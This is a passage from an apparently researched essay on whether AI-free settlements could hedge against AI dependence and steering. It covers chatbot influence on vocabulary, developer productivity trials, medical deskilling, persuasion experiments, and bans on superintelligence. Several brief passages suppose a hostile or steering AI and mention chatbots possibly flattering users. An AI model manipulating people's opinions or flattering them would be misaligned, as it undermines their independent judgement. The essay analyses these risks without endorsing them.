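Suppose people say a certain word 10 times per million words before chatbots arrive. Afterwards users say it 16 times per million, and non-users, who hear it from users, say it 13 times. Comparing the two groups shows a difference of 3, although chatbots raised the users' rate by 6.

More generally, if AI changes its users by an amount E, and non-users absorb a share q of that change, then

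measured difference = E − qE = (1 − q)E

In the example, q is 0.5, so the comparison misses half the effect. If q were 0.9, it would miss nine-tenths. If q were 1, non-users would absorb the whole effect, the two groups would look identical, and a researcher might conclude that AI had no influence.

Comparing users with their own past avoids this problem, but it credits the chatbot with changes that would have happened anyway. If the word was already coming into fashion and would have reached 12 per million without any chatbot, then the chatbot added 4 for users and 1 for non-users, and q is only 0.25. The observed figures of 10, 16 and 13 would be the same whether the chatbot caused all of the rise or only part of it. To tell which, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual baseline or measure it in people whom AI has not reached.

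### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Spoken words are useful evidence because researchers can count them and speakers can't paste them in from a chatbot. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. To find these words, they had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT and counted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. The current version of the paper covers podcasts up to April 2026 and includes 824,634 episodes, about 737,000 hours, that passed a test for unscripted conversation.

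The researchers then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a blend of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its use matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They took the blend's use after the release as the baseline.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the baseline predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Its use rose by roughly 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

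Use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below its baseline in science podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their baselines. People can apparently resist an influence once they notice it, but most influences never become so widely known. If non-users avoid a word because it sounds like AI, q is negative, and comparing them with users exaggerates the effect.

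The best evidence that chatbots cause such changes comes from an experiment by Yakura and colleagues in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This is strong evidence of direct influence, but the test came minutes after the game, so it didn't measure how long the habit lasts.

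The evidence from podcasts is more open to dispute. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of conversation on science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became more common overall, while 87 of their synonyms did not. But the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, "realm" and "crucial" became rarer, and "align" may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI. Their sample had only 1,326 episodes, and their later period ran into 2025, when "delve" was already declining, which may explain why they found less. Anderson and colleagues also point out that many of these words were spreading before ChatGPT, and that they could not show what would have happened without it.

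Neither team knew which speakers used chatbots, so neither could measure q. Yakura and colleagues simulated spillover in a social network. One well-connected source that never changed its vocabulary spread its preferred word to people who had no contact with it. The simulation shows how spillover could work but not how much there is. Yakura and colleagues also acknowledge that spillover may affect their synthetic control, because ChatGPT could have changed how often people use the words that make up the control.

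People may pass words on about as well as chatbots do. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compared second-language learners' conversations with an AI and with human partners. The AI introduced more than twice as many new words, about 80 against 36. After adjusting for this and for how much the learners spoke, the study found no reliable overall difference in how many words the learners adopted. In the second of their two conversations, though, learners talking to the AI did adopt more than those talking to a person.

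### When a chatbot answers for a person

Another problem with written evidence is that the supposed author may not have written it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words favoured by chatbots became more common in news writing in most of the 34 languages after ChatGPT's release. Some journalists may have absorbed the words, while others may have had a chatbot draft the article. Anderson and colleagues call this uncertainty "human-authorship indeterminacy" and studied unscripted speech to avoid it.

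The problem is worst in text that is supposed to record what somebody thinks. Conference organisers want reviewers to give their own expert opinion of a paper, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at AI conferences. Surveys and crowd work (small online tasks done for money) are also exposed, because people paid a fixed fee per questionnaire can finish more of them by using a chatbot to answer.

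Suppose 40% of people support a new dam, 70% of chatbot answers support it, and chatbots fill in 30% of the questionnaires. The survey will show 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49% support. If chatbots fill in half the questionnaires the next year, support will appear to rise to 55% although nobody has changed their mind, and a researcher watching for a steering failure would think one had begun.

It is hard to establish what share of survey answers come from chatbots, because software still struggles to detect AI writing. Interviewing people face to face would remove most chatbot answers, but not the opinions people had already taken from a chatbot. An AI-free settlement could provide answers without either problem, as long as it stayed isolated from AI influence.

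### Developers who would not work without AI

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning AI use at random. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time.

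That result is about old tools, and METR tried to update it in a study that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

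In the raw data, developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

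Suppose AI would save developers ten hours on each of 20 tasks and one hour on each of 80 others, an average of 2.8 hours per task. If the developers withhold half of the 20 from the experiment, the average for the remaining 90 tasks is 2 hours. The experiment then understates the average time saved by more than a quarter, even though it randomised every task it received.

A failsafe settlement would have the same problem, because few of the people who gain most from AI would choose to live there. METR's difficulty arose within about a year of the first trial. Founders who wait until everyone relies on AI may find few volunteers and learn little from those who join.

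METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. In May, METR (2026) also published a survey asking 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Such answers are easy to collect, but in the 2025 trial developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Doctors on the days without AI

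The evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, software that highlights possible growths switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

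The researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors' experience on days with AI may have changed how they worked on the days without it, which were supposed to show normal practice. During the same three months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% of those without it, so AI seems to have helped by 2.9 points. Compared with the original 28.4%, however, detection was 3.1 points lower with AI and 6 points lower without it. In the formula, E is −3.1 and q is about 1.94, so spillover turns the apparent loss into a measured gain of (1 − 1.94) × −3.1, or about +2.9.

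The fall of 3.1 points could be due to chance, so these figures don't prove that the software made detection worse. But they cast doubt on earlier trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, and suggest that part of the gain may have come from doctors doing worse on the colonoscopies without AI.

The study has real weaknesses. It compared periods before and after the software arrived without randomisation, and the centres' workload nearly doubled between them because Poland had suspended its national screening programme. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the result. Its search found direct evidence of lost skill in medicine only in this study.

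A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres, so their percentages in this table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

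| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, the improvement in detection with AI was statistically significant only for the less experienced doctors. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly after the researchers removed the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be a habit that fades. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

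Whether AI use erodes medical skill is therefore contested. If the loss does fade, a city doctor who moved to the valley might regain the skill within months. Neither study covers doctors who have never worked unaided, since even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Doctors who had always worked with AI would have no unaided skill to regain, and after a few decades they might be the only doctors left outside the valley.

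### Persuasion that resembles deliberation

AI can also change what people believe, sometimes for the better. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The two are hard to tell apart because a chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention. When Jones and Bergen reviewed the research, it was unclear whether chatbots were much more persuasive than people.

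*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots with a process that many people already trust, the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Pollsters record the participants' views before and after. If talking to a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is benign.

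The experiment had 4,088 American participants, 65 policy proposals and six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policies such as tax reform or voting rules with a chatbot for about ten minutes. The rest talked to it about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI, though some of this change is the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice.

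Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts tended to match those in the earlier polls. The travel group's shifts did not, so discussing policy seems to have mattered, not just contact with a chatbot. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.31 points closer, while the chatbots left the gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

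The experiment is strong evidence that an ordinary chatbot can move opinions in ten minutes. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot's influence is mostly good, because two processes can move opinions in the same direction for different reasons. An average over 65 proposals could also hide a model that was fair on 64 and pushed hard on one that mattered to its maker. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually.

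These six models had no instruction to persuade anyone, and the shifts they caused were modest compared with those in a 2025 study, cited by Hewitt and colleagues, in which researchers told chatbots to be persuasive. An AI that meant to steer people would presumably cause larger shifts.

The six models also had very similar effects. If that holds generally, a town can't protect itself from steering by using a chatbot from a different company than everyone else does. Models that push people the same way are another possible common-cause failure.

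*DeliberationBench* depends on polls that AI has not influenced, and those polls will go out of date. The ones it uses date from 2019 to 2023, and it leaves out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. In new polls, more and more participants will have formed their opinions with a chatbot. A failsafe settlement could hold its own deliberative polls, although the opinions of eight thousand farmers might not help much in judging a national tax reform.

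### What a settlement would have to keep out

Everyone in these studies lived among people who used AI, so the studies show ways its influence can spread but not how much would reach an isolated settlement. Four routes need attention.

**Texts.** *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the medical and biological abstracts published in 2024. If a valley doctor read 200 of them, a model would have worked on about 27. It probably only polished the English in many of these, so fewer would contain ideas that came from AI. A library that accepted nothing published after November 2022 would avoid nearly all of this influence, but its doctors would never learn about later treatments.

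**Imported goods.** In February 2026 METR estimated that one AI tool, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. A new tractor or water pump may therefore run on code that an AI wrote. None of these experiments tested whether using such a machine changes what people value, but it probably changes their values less than a conversation would. The bigger danger is a dependence failure, which would happen if the machine broke and nobody in the valley could repair it.

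**Advice from visitors.** Even small influences from visitors can add up. Suppose conversations with them close 5% of the remaining gap between the valley's habits and the city's each year. The valley will have moved 64% of the way after 20 years and 87% after 40. Restricting devices, as the Amish do, wouldn't stop this, because a visitor can leave her phone at the border and still repeat advice she got from an AI.

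**Teachers trained with AI.** A teacher trained with AI who has 30 new pupils a year reaches 1,200 over a 40-year career, much like the well-connected source in Yakura's simulation. Her training may also make her better at her job. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality. A settlement that turned such teachers away might have to accept worse ones, but hiring them would pass an AI's way of working on to its children. It could hire them only for the first few years, to train local replacements, but the replacements would still have learnt from people trained with AI.

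Founders could check whether AI influence is reaching the settlement by tracking words that chatbots favour. They would record ordinary conversations when the settlement was founded and every five years after that, then compare how often people used those words and similar words that chatbots don't favour. If a favoured word rose from 10 to 16 per million in a city that uses AI and from 10 to 11 in the settlement, while the similar words stayed level in both places, about a sixth of the influence would be getting through. The founders would have to keep the list secret, or residents might avoid the words, as people came to avoid "delve". They would need to test opinions separately, because a belief about how to raise children may spread much faster or slower than a word.

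## Local bans, manual backups and global bans in policy

The founders of a new settlement can write its rules on AI before anyone moves in, but an existing city has to impose them on people who already live there. In October 2026 Dave Rollo, a council member in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed an ordinance to outlaw superintelligence within the city. Repealing it would take the votes of 95% of the electorate.

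### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Rollo began with nonbinding resolutions. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that he dropped an early one after Indiana University, which is in the city, commented on it. In June 2026 the council passed a similar resolution 9–0. Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution 2026-10 on the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges federal representatives to restrict AGI development unless it is guaranteed not to risk human extinction, and to seek international agreements that do the same. It also asks them to consider whether much less intelligent beings could control a superintelligence.

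The ordinance went further by allowing the city to fine violators or refer them to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The council narrowed the text to avoid affecting ordinary AI users, then passed it 7–0 on 4 November with two members absent.

Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ban on 19 November. The council would need six of its nine votes to override her, and could first try at its 2 December meeting, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). Rollo said after the veto that he still hoped to work with Thomson on a version she would sign.

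Thomson had signed the June resolution, so she doesn't seem to object to concern about superintelligence. In her statement, in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it has to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. She also feared that the ban would discourage researchers and investors.

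The 95% rule is odd for a law that Rollo presented as a stopgap until the state or Congress acts. If 20,000 people voted, 1,001 of them could keep the ban in place. The rule might not have bound later councils, because American courts generally let a council repeal an earlier council's ordinary law by a simple majority, even if the law says otherwise.

A failsafe settlement might still want a rule like this, because an AI trying to get in would have to persuade nearly everybody. But if the founders were wrong about the danger, a few hundred holdouts could stop everyone else from correcting the mistake. Requiring two simple majority votes ten years apart might be a better safeguard. The effects of any persuasion would have to last a decade, but a settlement that had really changed its mind could still let AI in.

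### What a city can keep out

A city can refuse to buy an AI system for its own offices, and it can penalise a company that runs one there. It has much less control over a resident who uses a system running in another state. The company running that system may have no staff or property in the city, and the resident's encrypted traffic looks much like anyone else's. To find out what she is using, the city would have to monitor her devices or ask the company.

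The penalties would also be small for a large AI developer. Indiana caps most city fines at $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for each later one. Even if every day counted as a new violation, a company would pay about $2.7 million for a full year.

The Amish enforce their rules on technology without this kind of surveillance, though imperfectly, because members have agreed to the rules and live close together. Bloomington has about 80,000 residents, most of whom never agreed to give up any technology. A settlement of volunteers could enforce a ban more gently than an existing city, which is a reason to found a new town instead of converting an old one.

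Even perfect enforcement of the ordinance would not have made Bloomington a failsafe settlement, because it covered only superintelligence. Rollo defines superintelligence as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually every cognitive field and can improve its own technology without continuous supervision. He stressed that this is "emphatically not" what local businesses and the university use. Residents would still ask today's assistants about their marriages and their votes, so the ordinance would not protect them from a steering failure that those assistants caused.

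The ordinance also wouldn't protect Bloomington from a hostile superintelligence somewhere else. Rollo calls the technology "a deadly risk for everyone", and if he is right, a system in California would be as deadly to the city as a local one. The ordinance makes more sense as a first step toward wider rules. WBIW reports that local leaders hoped it would encourage other cities, and eventually higher levels of government, to set similar standards.

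### Moratoria on data centres

Other American cities have sought to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. In Michigan, the City of Lansing's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance # 1359* (2026) announces a moratorium on new data centres from 28 July 2026. In Minneapolis, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the council's data-centre rules. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step* reports that the council failed to override the veto in November and then moved to fast-track new rules.

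These measures are much easier to enforce than Bloomington's. A data centre needs land, a building permit and a large power connection, and an inspector can see whether anyone is building one. But the measures don't change residents' use of AI. A signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds, so someone in Lansing won't notice any extra delay if her answer comes from a computer several states away.

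A moratorium on data centres could even make a dependence failure slightly worse. If a storm cut the long-distance cables, a hospital might still reach software running on a computer across town, but not software running in Virginia. But a town without a data centre doesn't come to rely on the tax revenue from one, so it could more easily turn against AI later. If enough places refused data centres, the shortage of sites might also slow AI development everywhere, although companies can usually look for a place that wants the money.

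### Keeping the lights on by hand

Governments have done more to ensure that essential systems can run without advanced software, which is a modest form of the hedge. The best example began in December 2015, when hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

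US senators worried that American utilities, whose grids were more automated, would recover less easily. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It set up a two-year pilot programme in which the national laboratories would work with volunteer utilities to find weaknesses and test ways of isolating critical equipment. The methods to be tested included analogue devices, physical controls and other systems without digital parts. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to evaluate the results and draft a national strategy.

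An analogue device helps because nobody can reprogram it from a distance. Suppose software controls the speed of a turbine, and a spring-loaded bolt flies outward and shuts off the steam if the turbine spins too fast. An attacker or a faulty AI could order a dangerous speed, but the bolt would respond only to the turbine's actual speed. Because the two safeguards have different weaknesses, a single cause is less likely to make both fail than it would be with two computers running the same code.

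Manual controls also need people who can reach them. If a utility has 300 substations and 20 crews, and each substation takes a crew two hours including travel, restoring them all takes 30 hours. If automation leads the utility to keep only five crews, the same job takes five days. The law funded research into equipment but did not require utilities to keep the crews.

Rules that require a human fallback are usually narrow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When it permits such a decision, the company must generally let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. A bank whose AI refuses a loan therefore needs an employee who can reconsider the refusal. But the bank doesn't have to be able to process all its loans without the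 AI, and the employee might be reading the AI's own summary of the case.

Aviation has a better way of preserving a skill. Since 2019, US regulators have required airlines to train pilots to fly by hand in a simulator, including a departure and an arrival. The rule covers autopilots, not modern AI, but it makes pilots practise doing the work themselves. The doctors who became worse at finding growths had no such requirement. A similar rule for hospitals might require every doctor to read some scans without software each month.

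These measures protect only against dependence failure. Being able to restart a grid by hand helps if the AI running it breaks down, but a hostile AI could attack the crews. Manual restart also doesn't help with a steering failure, because the power would stay on. Engineers who practise with manual switches every month may still get all their political opinions from a chatbot. Working fallbacks would also, by Gruetzemacher's argument, make officials more willing to order a shutdown.

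Manual backups cost much less than a settlement. The $11.5 million that Congress authorised is about 5% of the $240 million in income that eight thousand settlers might give up each year by working without AI. A grid with manual controls also protects everyone connected to it, including people who would never move to a settlement.

### Stopping superintelligence everywhere

The main alternative to preparing for a superintelligence's mistakes is to prevent anyone from building one, an idea supported by people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a statement also signed by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably".

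The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, organised the statement. Its head, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, sets out a fuller plan in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality across many tasks, and autonomy. A system with one or two of these properties can be a useful tool. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. A system with all three could replace people instead of helping them, and whoever built it would probably lose control of it.

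Aguirre proposes four measures.

- Developers and chip owners would account for the computing power they use.
- Governments would cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict legal liability, which in some cases would fall on executives personally.
- Safety requirements would become tougher as systems became more capable, autonomous and general.

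He would build "Tool AI" instead, and thinks it could deliver most of the benefits people hope for from AGI, including new medicines.

A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twenty times as many operations, by outside estimates. The agreement would let people keep using current AI applications that are safe.

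Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, much of the treaty concerns verification. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were leading AI chips when released in 2022, would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use half of that. Sixteen of them would then need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a small hidden cluster couldn't break the limit quickly.

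Limiting computing power isn't enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with it. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵, slightly more than GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to stop research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This resembles the pause on better algorithms that Christiano now wants from AI companies, but it would bind governments and last much longer.

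On either account, a protected enclave would not be enough. Beckstead's overkill objection applies to it, and its residents could not control what happens outside. They could follow all their own rules and still die because of a mistake at a laboratory on another continent. Even if they survived, the enclave would have protected only a small fraction of humanity.

### If a global ban fails

A defender of settlements can reply that a global ban may never happen, or may not hold. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to gain much support because it conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republicans who control Congress. An effective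 treaty would have to include the United States, China and every other country that could build a large data centre.

Defining what to ban is another obstacle. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might cover products already on sale. Rollo's definition is too narrow, since a company could avoid it by keeping one engineer nominally in charge of a system that improves itself.

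A settlement needs far less agreement than a global ban. A few thousand volunteers could start one without persuading China, and most of the burden would fall on them. A ban would make everyone in the world do without whatever a safe superintelligence might have provided. If a cure would save a million lives a year and the ban delayed it by ten years, ten million people would die waiting, unless Aguirre is right that narrower tools could find the cure anyway.

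But being cheaper doesn't make the settlement a better purchase. In the rough model, a settlement's benefit is p × s × i × u × v. If a campaign for a ban has a chance b of preventing the mistake, its benefit is p × b × v, assuming the same value is at stake. Before counting costs, the campaign is therefore worth more whenever b is greater than s × i × u. That product is 6% in the starting case and 0.12% against a hostile AI. In the hostile case, a campaign with a 1% chance of success would be worth about eight times as much as the settlement.

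A ban on superintelligence would leave today's assistants in use, along with any dependence on them. So it would prevent few of the dependence failures for which a settlement looks most useful, and do little about slow changes in what people want. Even under a successful treaty, nearly everyone might grow up with an AI tutor, and nobody would know how they would have turned out without one. People who want to guard against both kinds of danger could reasonably support both a ban and a settlement, although they would have to divide their time and money between the two.

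No government appears to fund a failsafe settlement. Brazil and India pay to keep outsiders away from isolated peoples, but for those peoples' sake and not as insurance for everyone else. The US programme paid for backup equipment, and Bloomington's ordinance would not have provided any funding. Anyone who wants to found a settlement soon will probably have to rely on private money.

### Moral hazard

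A settlement could also make a disaster more likely through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when something else will absorb part of the loss. A family with good fire insurance, for example, may stop checking the wiring. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had led people to drive less carefully, so that fewer drivers died but more pedestrians did. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, but his example fits AI well because people outside the settlement, like the pedestrians, would face the added risk without the added protection.

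A small increase in risk would be enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose a settlement recovers a fraction r of what a disaster would otherwise destroy, and that its existence raises the chance of disaster from p to p′. The expected loss falls only if

p′ × (1 − r) < p

If r is s × i × u, the settlement recovers 6% in the starting case. With p at 10%, it does more harm than good once p′ passes about 10.6%. Against a hostile AI, where r is 0.12%, the limit is about 10.01%. One company skipping a round of safety tests because "humanity has a backup" might raise the risk by more than that 0.01 percentage points.

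Nobody has measured whether anyone would behave this way. Most AI developers would gain very little personal safety from a settlement of eight thousand strangers. If a worldwide lottery assigned the places, each person's chance of getting one would be about one in a million. An executive who had reserved places for his family, or a rich investor who had paid for the town, would have a much stronger incentive.

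A settlement could lead voters and officials to take more risk, even if they didn't expect to live there. A senator who opposed a ban might point to the settlement as proof that the country had prepared for the worst. An AI company might pay for the settlement and list it among its safety measures. Covering all the income the settlers gave up would cost $240 million a year, which might be less than the cost of delaying a new model by a few months.

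A settlement might also have the opposite effect and lead people to take the danger more seriously, because they see their neighbours sell their houses and move there to get away from AI. The settlers could also campaign for restraint. Founders could make this effect more likely by refusing money from AI companies and reserving no places for the people who run them. They could also publish their own estimate of how little the town would help against a hostile AI, which would make it harder for a senator to call it a backup for humanity.
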